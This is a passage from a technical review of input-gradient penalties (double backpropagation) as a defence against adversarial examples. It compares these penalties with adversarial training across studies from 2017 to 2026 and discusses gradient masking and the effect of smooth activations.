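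In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) report that Papernot and colleagues had mentioned double backpropagation as a possible defence. Ross and Doshi-Velez knew of no earlier analysis of how well it worked. They implemented it in TensorFlow and tested it, 25 years after Drucker and Le Cun's journal article.

These works differ in whether they cite the original methods:

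| Work | Approach | Original method cited |
|---|---|---|
| Leen | Distorted copies as a slope penalty | Tangent propagation |
| Bishop | Noise as a slope penalty | Neither |
| Gu and Rigazio | Jacobian penalty on each layer | Neither |
| *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* | Defensive distillation | Double backpropagation, in passing |
| Ororbia and colleagues | Input-gradient penalty by finite differences | Neither |
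| Ross and Doshi-Velez | Double backpropagation in TensorFlow | Double backpropagation |

Ororbia and colleagues cited Pearlmutter's algorithm for Hessian-vector products, so they knew the relevant mathematics but apparently not its earlier use for the same penalty. The changing names probably made the older work harder to find. Someone searching for contractive penalties, smoothing or adversarial training in 2014 had little reason to look for "double backpropagation", because that name describes how to compute the penalty rather than its purpose.

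## What happened when the penalty was tried against adversarial examples?

Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups found that penalising the input gradient makes image classifiers harder to fool, though usually less so than adversarial training does. The measured benefit depended on the attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez found the penalty very effective against adversarial examples made for other networks, but in a later test by another group, a ten-step attack aimed directly at the penalised network reduced its accuracy to zero.

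### Why a small input gradient should help

Suppose an attacker may add any change δ to an input x, provided that its L2 norm is at most ε. If the loss is nearly linear around x, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ

The last term is largest when δ points along the gradient and has length ε, so the worst increase in the loss is ε‖∇ₓL‖, where ‖∇ₓL‖ is the L2 norm of the input gradient. If the attacker may instead change each pixel by up to ε, the worst choice moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and the increase is ε times the L1 norm. This attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step.

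The same approximation helps explain why images are so easy to attack, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Suppose a unit adds up d inputs with weights of about 1/√d, a usual size at the start of training. Random changes of size ε mostly cancel and move the output by about ε. An attacker who chooses the sign of every change can make them all add up, moving the output by about ε√d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, √d is about 55. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that whole ReLU networks follow this rule before training. They found the same growth after training on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 pixels a side, unless they regularised the networks strongly.

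The argument holds only while the loss is nearly linear. In the one-weight network with w = 10, x = 1 and t = 9.99, the error is 0.01 and the input gradient is 0.1, so moving x by 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.01 if the loss were linear. The output actually rises from 10 to 11 and the loss rises by 0.51, which is 51 times as much.

Finlay and Oberman turned this limitation into a formula. Let m be the margin by which the right class beats the runner-up, g the norm of the margin's input gradient, and ω(ε) the largest error of the linear approximation within the radius ε. No change of size ε can alter the classification if

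m − ω(ε) ≥ εg

With a margin of 0.6, a gradient norm of 2 and a radius of 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.4, so the guarantee holds as long as ω is at most 0.2. A robust network therefore needs a large margin and a nearly linear loss as well as a small gradient. An exact gradient penalty acts directly only on the gradient. Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network, so Finlay and Oberman could only estimate this bound.

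### Transferred attacks and direct attacks

In November 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation against adversarial examples, using cross-entropy in place of Drucker and Le Cun's squared error. Lyu and colleagues had already used a gradient penalty against FGSM and another early attack, according to the 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*.

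Ross and Doshi-Velez trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST digits, on house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN) and on letters in many fonts (notMNIST). They compared four versions:

- an undefended network;
- a network with the gradient penalty;
- a network with defensive distillation;
- a network with adversarial training, which averaged the loss on normal images and on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3.

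To choose λ, they trained networks with a range of values and attacked each one with FGSM examples made for other networks. They kept the λ that gave the highest accuracy on these examples, as long as the network remained at least 97% as accurate on normal images.

They then made adversarial examples for each of the four versions and tested every version on all the examples. An attack is direct, or "white-box", if the attacker uses the gradients of the network under attack. An attack is transferred if the attacker makes the examples for one network and uses them on another.

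The penalised networks resisted transferred FGSM examples on all three datasets. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the strength used in training, but the penalty generally did better against larger changes. The penalised networks seemed vulnerable to direct attacks. Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), reports more precisely that, as these attacks grew stronger, the accuracy of the penalised networks fell more slowly than that of undefended networks but faster than that of adversarially trained ones.

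Ross and Doshi-Velez selected λ for robustness to transferred attacks, so their good result on those attacks should be treated with some caution. Examples made to fool a penalised network also fooled all the other networks. An attacker without access to the defender's weights could therefore train a penalised network and use it to make adversarial examples.

Combining the penalty with adversarial training worked better than either method alone. On SVHN, the combination gave the best accuracy against direct attacks and against examples from ordinary networks, though it still failed against examples from penalised networks. The two defences seem to work differently, since on MNIST they left the networks vulnerable to different sets of examples.

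### A pilot study with 11 people

Ross and Doshi-Velez also used two attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer. The targeted gradient sign method lowers the loss for a class the attacker chooses, in one step or several. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach changes one or two pixels at a time until the network predicts the chosen class.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because these attacks can change an image so much that it looks like the target. If a 0 now looks like a 6, classifying it as a 6 is hardly an error. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore showed 11 people 30 altered images each, which all the networks had classified as the attacker's target. The participants didn't know the original digits and were asked for the most plausible and second most plausible label for each image.

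| Judgement | Undefended network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: people chose the target | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: people chose the target | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person named the target as either choice or found the image unrecognisable. On both datasets, the penalised network had the highest share of reasonable mistakes. This fits the first-order argument, since fooling a network with small gradients should require larger and more visible changes. But the differences from the undefended network had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so they could be due to chance. The study also left out adversarial training and used a variant of the penalty that measures how fast the network's predictions move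 towards or away from complete uncertainty.

### Why weak attacks flattered many defences

On MNIST and notMNIST, the distilled networks withstood direct FGSM attacks only because their gradients had become too small for the computer to represent, so the attacks left the images unchanged. When Ross and Doshi-Velez used adversarial examples generated from another network, the distilled networks did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse.

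This is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples although the examples still exist. It can easily happen in the two-class classifier from the section on double backpropagation, whose logit for the right class is sx. At x = 1 with s = 1,000, the computer rounds the probability of the right class to exactly 1 and the input gradient to exactly 0. The gradient then gives FGSM no direction in which to move the input, but the boundary between the classes is still at x = 0, as it is for every positive s.

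Double backpropagation's penalty is also zero in this example. A network could therefore reduce the penalty by masking its gradients instead of becoming more robust, so researchers had good reason to distrust gradient penalties.

This suspicion was justified for many other defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, none of which was a penalty on the input gradient. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and one of these still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range.

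The attack that became the usual test is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many small FGSM steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the image back within the permitted range whenever it leaves it. Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than a direct attack that uses them.
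- An attack still fails on some images when it may change the pixels without limit.

Weak attacks can make even a network without any special defence look more robust than it is, as Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*. One undefended network got 28.7% of CIFAR-10 images right under FGSM. When they retried the failed attacks with the gradient for the second most likely class, which does not vanish when the network is confident, accuracy fell to 9.9%. Another network, trained with excessive weight decay, got 7.1% right under a five-step attack, compared with 0.1% for a network without regularisation. After 100 steps, the advantage disappeared.

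By these standards, the penalised networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez do not appear to have masked their gradients. Direct attacks on them worked, and examples made by following their gradients fooled other networks too. According to Ross, the difference is that the penalty makes gradients smaller but more informative, so an attacker has to change the input more but can still tell which direction to change it in.

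### Small changes: nearly the same as adversarial training

The first-order argument also connects the penalty with adversarial training. Suppose training uses the average of the loss on a normal image and the loss after the worst change of size ε. If the loss is nearly linear, this average is

½L + ½(L + ε‖∇ₓL‖) = L + ½ε‖∇ₓL‖

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for every norm used to limit the attack, training on adversarial examples corresponds to penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training on FGSM examples corresponds to a penalty on the gradient's L1 norm, and training on attacks of limited L2 norm corresponds to a penalty on its L2 norm. They identify the L2 case with double backpropagation, although Drucker and Le Cun's penalty squares the norm.

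Finlay and Oberman showed one way to derive the squared penalty. In their derivation, an attacker can change the input by any length r, but r²/(2c) is subtracted from the attacker's gain. If the gradient has norm g, the change raises the loss by rg, so the net gain is rg − r²/(2c). This is largest when r = cg, where it equals ½cg². The squared penalty therefore corresponds to an attacker who makes larger changes where the loss is steeper.

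Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using L1 and L2 gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD training, each at many strengths. All these methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever method had produced them. Using the L1 or the L2 norm in the penalty also made little difference, because the two norms were almost exactly proportional in these networks.

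However, the attacker could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about 1.3 grey levels out of 255. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 levels (8/255). The experiment therefore supports the first-order argument for very small changes, where the linear approximation should be most accurate, but does not show that the two methods work equally well against larger ones.

They also found that during training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Small gradients on the training images therefore do not necessarily carry over to new images. This is less encouraging than the toy experiment by Varga and colleagues, in which a gradient penalty also smoothed the learned curve between the training points.

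### Larger changes: the penalty alone was not enough

Seck and colleagues allowed much larger changes, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They penalised the L1 norm of each output's gradient instead of the loss's gradient, to keep the penalty from fading as the network learned. They trained three networks on MNIST, ten times for each λ, and attacked them directly with FGSM.

| Network | Accuracy under attack, λ = 0.1 | Accuracy under attack, λ = 50 |
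|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 22.6% | 45.1% |
| B, convolutional | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| C, fully connected | 13.7% | 29.9% |

The stronger penalty roughly doubled accuracy under attack and kept accuracy on normal digits at about 99%, but Seck and colleagues concluded that the gain was clearly not enough to call the networks robust. Even the improved accuracy may overstate their robustness, because FGSM is a weak attack. The results for network C also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points at λ = 50.

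Papernot and colleagues, who introduced defensive distillation, had predicted this kind of failure because double backpropagation limits sensitivity only very near the training examples. Seck and colleagues agreed and added the penalty to adversarial training, applying it at both the original image and its adversarial copy. For network C, this raised accuracy under attack from 95.5% to 97.3% at λ = 50, but at λ = 1,000 accuracy fell to 94.7%. For network B, the penalty slightly lowered accuracy under attack at λ = 10.

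### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019

Finlay and Oberman got stronger results with their finite-difference version of the penalty. They attacked 1,000 random images from each dataset with four methods: PGD, a second gradient-based attack, an attack that uses no gradients, and one that searches along the boundary between classes. For each image they recorded the smallest change any of the four found. PGD found it for most images, but another attack found a smaller change for a significant share, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated robustness.

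These are the error rates when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 2/255 or 8/255:

| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, penalty with λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10, penalty with λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% |
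| ImageNet, ordinary | 6.9% | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, penalty with λ = 0.1 | 7.7% | 70.6% | 97.5% |
| ImageNet, penalty with λ = 1 | 10.3% | 52.8% | 95.9% |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5% better than their best penalised networks. This matches the gap, under attacks of up to 8/255, between the penalised network and the one adversarially trained on changes of 2/255. The adversarially trained network was more accurate in every test, including the one without an attack. Adversarial training at 8/255 beat the penalty by nearly 13 points at that limit, but it made many more errors on normal images. The penalty's advantage was that training took less than half as long.

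On ImageNet, the penalty clearly helped against small changes but hardly at all against larger ones. Finlay and Oberman used a lenient measure of error, counting a network as wrong only if the right label was missing from its five best guesses, and they reported no ImageNet results for an adversarially trained network. Their ImageNet networks had an L2 penalty, which is not the natural match for an attack that limits the change per pixel. When they measured attacks by L2 norm instead, the penalty raised the average change needed to fool the network from 0.55 to 1.75.

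Measurements on CIFAR-10 also suggest that gradient masking does not explain these gains. An L2 penalty with λ = 1 reduced the average gradient norm from 3.05 to 0.35, and the estimated error of a linear approximation of the loss within a radius of 0.5 from 1.80 to 0.02. Masking would have left a large approximation error, because the loss would still rise sharply close to the image. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave similar figures, 0.40 and 0.02.

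The other result came from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the majority is large enough, no change to the image within a certain radius can overturn the result. At an L2 radius of 0.5, this method guaranteed a correct answer for 37% of test images with the penalised network and 8% with the undefended one. The guarantee covers the vote rather than the network's answer to a single image, but masked gradients cannot produce it. Networks that other researchers had designed for smoothing reached 43% and 57%.

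### The effect on ordinary accuracy

With λ = 1, the penalty doubled Finlay and Oberman's error rate on normal CIFAR-10 images. Varga and colleagues instead chose λ for accuracy on normal images, testing up to 14 values on a separate set of images. They worked mostly with small training sets, where the penalty usually improved accuracy.

They also compared double backpropagation with the confidence penalty, a regulariser that needs less computation and discourages networks from giving one class nearly all the probability. On 2,000 MNIST digits, the confidence penalty reached 97.57% accuracy, double backpropagation reached 97.89%, and the two together reached 98.07%. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the confidence penalty did better, with 58.30% compared with 57.45% for double backpropagation. Double backpropagation gave no improvement on MNIST when the network used batch normalisation, which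 rescales the values inside a network during training.

Varga and colleagues did not test their networks on adversarial examples, so their results are evidence only about generalisation. The penalty may need to be stronger for resisting attacks than for its original purpose, improving generalisation. A mild penalty can improve accuracy when data are scarce, but one strong enough to resist attacks tends to reduce accuracy.

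### Re-tests with stronger attacks

In December 2019, Chan, Tay and colleagues used double backpropagation as a baseline for their own method in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*. They attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The table gives each network's accuracy.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
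| Ordinary | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Double backpropagation | 95.7% | 28.3% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Adversarial, seven-step | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 45.9% |

FGSM alone would have suggested that double backpropagation doubled the network's robustness. Five steps were enough to remove nearly all of it.

Finlay and Oberman's best penalised network classified about 41% of images correctly at the same limit. The strength of the penalty probably explains much of the difference. Double backpropagation slightly improved accuracy on normal images in the test by Chan and colleagues, while Finlay and Oberman's network lost nearly five points, which suggests that its penalty was much stronger. Finlay and Oberman also penalised the L1 norm, which matches attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and their finite differences discouraged upward curvature in the loss. The complete failure in the later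 test therefore shows only that a gradient penalty can be useless as a defence.

By the end of 2019, multi-step adversarial training was the strongest established defence. The gradient penalty took less computation but gave less protection. Finlay and Oberman acknowledged that earlier evidence for the penalty was mixed, and that after many cases of gradient masking, researchers had become sceptical of any defence based on small gradients.

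A later test supports the view that the penalty gave weak protection, rather than hiding the networks' weaknesses from gradient-based attacks. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on the whole Jacobian and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks that includes one without gradients. With perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy was 4% with the weakest penalty and 10% with the strongest, compared with 0% for undefended networks. The penalised networks showed none of the usual signs of gradient masking. PGD did more damage than FGSM, an attack without gradients did less than either, and attacks with no limit on perturbation size always succeeded.

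Adversarial training produced a much more robust network with similar accuracy on normal images. The network with the strongest penalty classified 63.5% of normal images correctly and 10% under AutoAttack, while an adversarially trained network reached 66% and 27.5%. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests a test set of only about 200 images, but a gap of 17.5 points is too large to be explained by sampling error. The comparison left open how well a gradient penalty could work with other architectures. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used one to train an ImageNet transformer that was nearly as robust as an adversarially trained one.

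## Why did ReLU networks gain little, and what changed with smooth activations?

In 2024, an image transformer trained with a penalty on its input gradient was 92% as accurate under attack as the same model trained adversarially. A similar penalty ruined a ReLU network but worked well when a smooth activation function replaced ReLU. This is probably because the penalty measures slopes only at the training images, and in a ReLU network the slope can change abruptly a tiny distance away.

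### A flat spot next to a steep slope

A ReLU network computes a fixed linear function within each of many small regions of the input space, because the same units stay active throughout a region. The slope of its output is constant inside a region and jumps at the border, where a unit switches on or off. A penalty at a training example therefore depends only on the slope in that example's region.

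For example, suppose a ReLU unit has the weighted sum 10x − 10.1 and a training example lies at x = 1. The sum there is −0.1, so the unit's output is flat and a penalty on its slope is zero. The slope jumps to 10 at x = 1.01, and an attacker who can move the input by 0.05 can get past that point. But the penalty's derivative is zero with respect to both the weight and the bias, so gradient descent on the penalty changes neither.

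With GELU, which rounds off the corner, the slope at x = 1 is already about 4.2. Lowering the bias by 0.1 reduces it to about 3.4, so training on the penalty pushes the bend away from the example. SiLU, another smooth activation, has nearly the same shape. But smoothing helps only near the bend. If the weight were 1,000 and the bend still at 1.01, the weighted sum at x = 1 would be −10, where GELU is almost as flat as ReLU.

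### Jumps during training

In 2019, Etmann analysed how these jumps affect training and showed that the penalty still varies with the weights even where it is constant in the input, so gradient descent has nonzero derivatives to follow. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output's slope at a fixed input changes linearly with each layer's weights and is constant only in the biases. Double backpropagation's penalty can change even with the biases, because it also depends on the error.

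The penalty still jumps whenever a change in a weight or bias switches a unit for that input. To see how much this matters, Etmann trained a small ReLU network on 1,500 points of a sine curve, then varied only one weight and one bias. For a single training point, the penalty's derivative jumped abruptly. When he averaged the derivative over a batch of 256 points, the jumps were small and close together, and the curve looked almost smooth. He concluded that training in batches makes the instability much less serious, which would explain why gradient penalties had worked with ReLU in practice.

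However, averaging does not solve the whole problem. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x − c) on 256 examples evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The slope is 1 for examples above c and 0 for those below, so the average squared slope is about 1 − c. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers this average from about 0.5 to 0.4 in roughly 26 small steps, one each time c passes an example. Between steps the average is constant. Backpropagation computes only the derivative between steps, which is zero for every example and therefore for the batch.

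Gradient descent cannot follow the slope of the average, even though the average looks smooth. With a smooth activation function, each example's slope would fall gradually as c passed it, and backpropagation would include that change. Double backpropagation gives the bias some derivative through the error, but it also leaves out the contribution of the jumps. So Etmann's argument shows why training need not become unstable, but not that training will make the network flat around its training examples.

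### A penalty on natural images alone

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues began by observing that robust networks have much smaller input gradients. On ImageNet, the average L1 norm was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. Within the robust network, the average was 11 for images that withstood a ten-step attack and 76 for those that did not.

They trained a Swin-B, which uses smooth activations, to minimise

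0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where L is the cross-entropy loss, ε is the attack radius of 4/255 and ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the L1 norm of the input gradient. The constant σ = 0.225 is there because the network receives pixel values divided by this number. Apart from the weight of 1.2, the penalty is the first-order estimate of the most an attacker can add to the loss. The network saw no attacked images during training.

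The comparison network was trained adversarially with a three-step attack at 4/255. Both networks started from a network pretrained on ImageNet in the ordinary way and trained for another 100 passes through the data. The table gives their accuracy on normal images and under AutoAttack.

| Attack radius | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.19% | 77.78% | 77.20% |
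| 1/255 | 0% | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 51.58% | 56.12% |

The gap grew from 0.42 percentage points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. Under a 100-step PGD attack, it kept widening at larger radii but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255. This fits the first-order argument, since the linear approximation gets worse with distance. Even so, the penalty worked much better against larger changes than the results from 2017 to 2019 had suggested. Training also took less than two thirds as long as adversarial training.

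A stronger penalty narrowed the gap slightly. With weights of 0.6 for the loss and 1.4 for the penalty, and 30 more passes through the data, accuracy at 4/255 rose to 52.48%. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 1.5 points.

### Replacing ReLU in the same network

Swin-B differs from older image classifiers in many ways, so its success alone does not show that smooth activations were responsible. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore changed only the activation function of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that normally uses ReLU:

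1. They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and made versions with GELU and SiLU in place of ReLU. The replacement reduced accuracy to 0%.
2. They trained these networks for three passes through the data to recover the lost accuracy, and gave the ReLU network the same extra training.
3. They copied each network, then trained one copy with the gradient penalty and the other with three-step adversarial training, for 50 passes each. They froze the statistics used in batch normalisation so that these would not affect the comparison.

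| Training | Activation | No attack | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU added 23 points to robust accuracy under the penalty, but only about one point under adversarial training. We would expect this difference if the jumps in ReLU's slope cause the problem. Adversarial training computes the loss at the perturbed image, which is often in another linear region, so it does not rely on the slope at the original image to predict that loss.

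The ReLU network failed both at the classification task and at resisting attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty on that gradient. Finlay and Oberman had raised the same concern earlier, as had Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, but neither group measured how much it mattered.

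The recipe used a batch size of 256, as in Etmann's toy example, so averaging over that many examples did not solve the ReLU network's problem. The two results are compatible, because Etmann examined the smoothness of the penalty in a tiny network and did not train that network with the penalty or attack it. His more reassuring view may hold for mild penalties, where the ordinary loss still has the most influence on training.

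The experiment compared the activation functions at only one penalty strength, and a ReLU network might do better with a weaker penalty. Milder penalties had not destroyed earlier classifiers, though they gave less protection. Even the smooth networks needed both a low initial learning rate and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, to avoid collapsing under strong penalties. Some of the earlier disappointing results may therefore have come from the training procedure rather than from ReLU.

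### Checking for masked gradients

To test for gradient masking, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried several other attacks on the penalised Swin-B, all limited to 4/255 per pixel.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100-step PGD, following the L2 direction | 65% |
| 100-step PGD, transferred from the adversarially trained network | 63.59% |
| 100-step PGD, direct | 54% |
| AutoAttack | 51.58% |

Several checks together make gradient masking an unlikely explanation. The transferred attack did much less damage than the direct one, but it should have done more if the penalty had masked the gradients. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised its success rate by only 0.02 points, and an extended version with additional attacks raised it by 0.08 points. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the permitted change grew, so the attacks did not get stuck.

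A comparison with one-step adversarial training supports the same conclusion. Training on FGSM examples matches the gradient penalty only to first order, and a network can learn to resist FGSM by making the loss curve sharply between the image and the FGSM example. The FGSM-trained Swin-B did this after about 43 passes through the data. At pass 57, it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The network trained with the gradient penalty did not collapse this way.

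### The loss still bends away from the images

The remaining gap seems to come from the space around the images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the slope and curvature of the loss on validation images, and how far the loss departs from a straight line within 4/255 of each image. These are the averages:

| Measurement | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
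| L2 norm of the input gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Largest curvature | about 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Departure from linearity | 0.0036 | 0.000019 | 0.000008 |

The two robust networks are almost identical at the images, but near them the penalised network departs from linearity about twice as much as the other. The gradient and curvature also rose faster in the penalised network when the researchers moved from an image towards its attacked version. They suggest that this network overfits to natural images, becoming flatter at them than around them. This is a milder form of the ReLU unit's problem, so smooth activations only reduce that problem.

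One possible remedy is to apply the penalty at shifted images. Adding Gaussian noise to the images during ten more training passes raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Applying the penalty to adversarial examples, starting from the adversarially trained network, raised it from 56.12% to 56.49%. Both gains are tiny, and the second version loses the method's main advantage, which is training without computing attacks.

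The gradient's direction may matter as well as its size. In both robust networks, input gradients were largest along the edges of objects, whereas the ordinary network had larger gradients in flat areas. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B to align the input gradient of a class score with the image's edges, without penalising the gradient's size. This network reached 35.02% under AutoAttack and 76.80% on normal images. Aligning the gradient may have changed its size indirectly, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of direction and size.

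A network whose gradients resemble the image may not classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust networks in general by generating 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asking 60 people to choose between the two labels. Another 17 robust classifiers, including two from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time on average, while the participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

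### How far does the ImageNet result carry?

The main evidence comes from one dataset and from pretrained networks, so it does not show whether the penalty works as well when training starts from random weights. The adversarial training also used a single radius, 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training at a smaller radius might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255, so the tiny gaps there may make the penalty look more competitive than it is.

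They obtained similar results on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, PreActResNet-18. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the network trained with the penalty reached 39.60% accuracy, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training. Gomes had reached only 10% at the same radius two years earlier. On normal images, the penalised network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one, with 77.74% against 69.81%.

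But the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, average 53.44% at this radius, and the best reaches 75.28%. Many of them are much larger or use extra training data, so we cannot tell from their scores how well a small network could do. The role of smoothness in the CIFAR-10 experiment is also unclear, because the researchers do not name the activation function. Their network, PreActResNet-18, normally uses ReLU. If it did here, a ReLU network can sometimes do well under a strong penalty after all.

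Reznik and colleagues provide an outside check of the ImageNet numbers. They ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 validation images, using published networks.

| Network | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| Swin-L from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 79.6% | 55.5% |
| Swin-L with adversarial training | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The score of 53.1% on 1,000 images is well within sampling error of the original 51.58%. This confirms the measurement but does not replicate the training. The larger Swin-L was still 6.8 points less robust than an adversarially trained Swin-L with the same accuracy on normal images. Longer training may explain part of this difference, since the adversarially trained network had 300 passes through the data and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used 100 for their Swin-B.

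Bunzel reports that the best ImageNet model on the leaderboard reaches 62.12% at 4/255 and 78.80% on normal images. It is a Swin-L modified after training by the MeanSparse method. The penalised Swin-B is about 10 points below it, but above the average of 46.69% for the 30 robust ImageNet models. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so higher scores may exist elsewhere.

Both methods reduce accuracy on normal images. Swin-B lost 6.4 points with the penalty and 7.0 with adversarial training. Across the 30 ImageNet models, Bunzel found an average loss of 8.5 points compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

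### Later work on smoothness and alternatives to the penalty

*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses smooth activations for a related reason. It trains a classifier to ignore misleading features by adding noise to them. As in Bishop's analysis, small noise acts like a penalty on slopes plus a curvature term. A ReLU network has zero curvature except at the borders between its linear regions, so the curvature term disappears from the formula. The classifier therefore uses GELU, which keeps that term.

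Changing the activation function does not always help. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that vision transformers already use the smooth activation GELU, so the benefit of smoothing them further is unclear, and that replacing activations can make a network less accurate. They propose a larger learning rate instead, and prove that, under certain assumptions, it leads ordinary training towards solutions with less curvature in the input. They aim to make explanations of a network's decisions stable under attack, so their results do not show that the decisions themselves become more robust.

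*DREG* reports that its layer-by-layer penalty consistently outperformed a penalty on the squared input gradient. The paper's explanation is that individual layers can amplify changes even when the overall gradient is small. But a later layer may cancel that amplification, as with Gu and Rigazio's layer penalties. The comparison is therefore evidence about how well *DREG* works as a general-purpose regulariser, but the explanation remains uncertain.

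*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares adversarial training with total-variation regularisation, which penalises variation in the network's output across the input space. Both methods made networks more robust and concentrated their input gradients on fewer pixels. A measure of this concentration rose from 0.12 to 0.20 with adversarial training and to 0.22 with total-variation regularisation, but stayed at 0.12 with weight decay.

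Input gradients can also guide training without a penalty on their size. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each part of an image by its input gradient and masks the parts where the product is largest. Training on the masked images improved robustness without adversarial examples. Because the gradient only selects what to mask, this method does not need to differentiate through the backward pass.

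### Robots and language models

*RobustVLA* (2025) applies a gradient penalty to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It penalises the squared input gradient of the chosen action's log-probability, so that noise in the observations changes the robot's behaviour less. A cap on the penalty prevents extreme values from dominating training. Above the cap, however, the penalty's derivative is zero, so it no longer reduces the gradient where the model is most sensitive.

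Text poses another difficulty because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a penalty can use derivatives with respect to these numbers. But a small step in the embedding space usually does not land on another word, so it is less clear which real changes to a text the penalty covers. The thesis *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) adapts Jacobian and Hessian penalties from computer vision to pretrained language models. It applies them to the representations in several layers, aiming to improve generalisation and make the models' confidence match their accuracy.

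*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off similar to the one for images. Regularisers such as a Jacobian penalty on the embeddings usually take less computation than adversarial training, but can protect less against targeted attacks.

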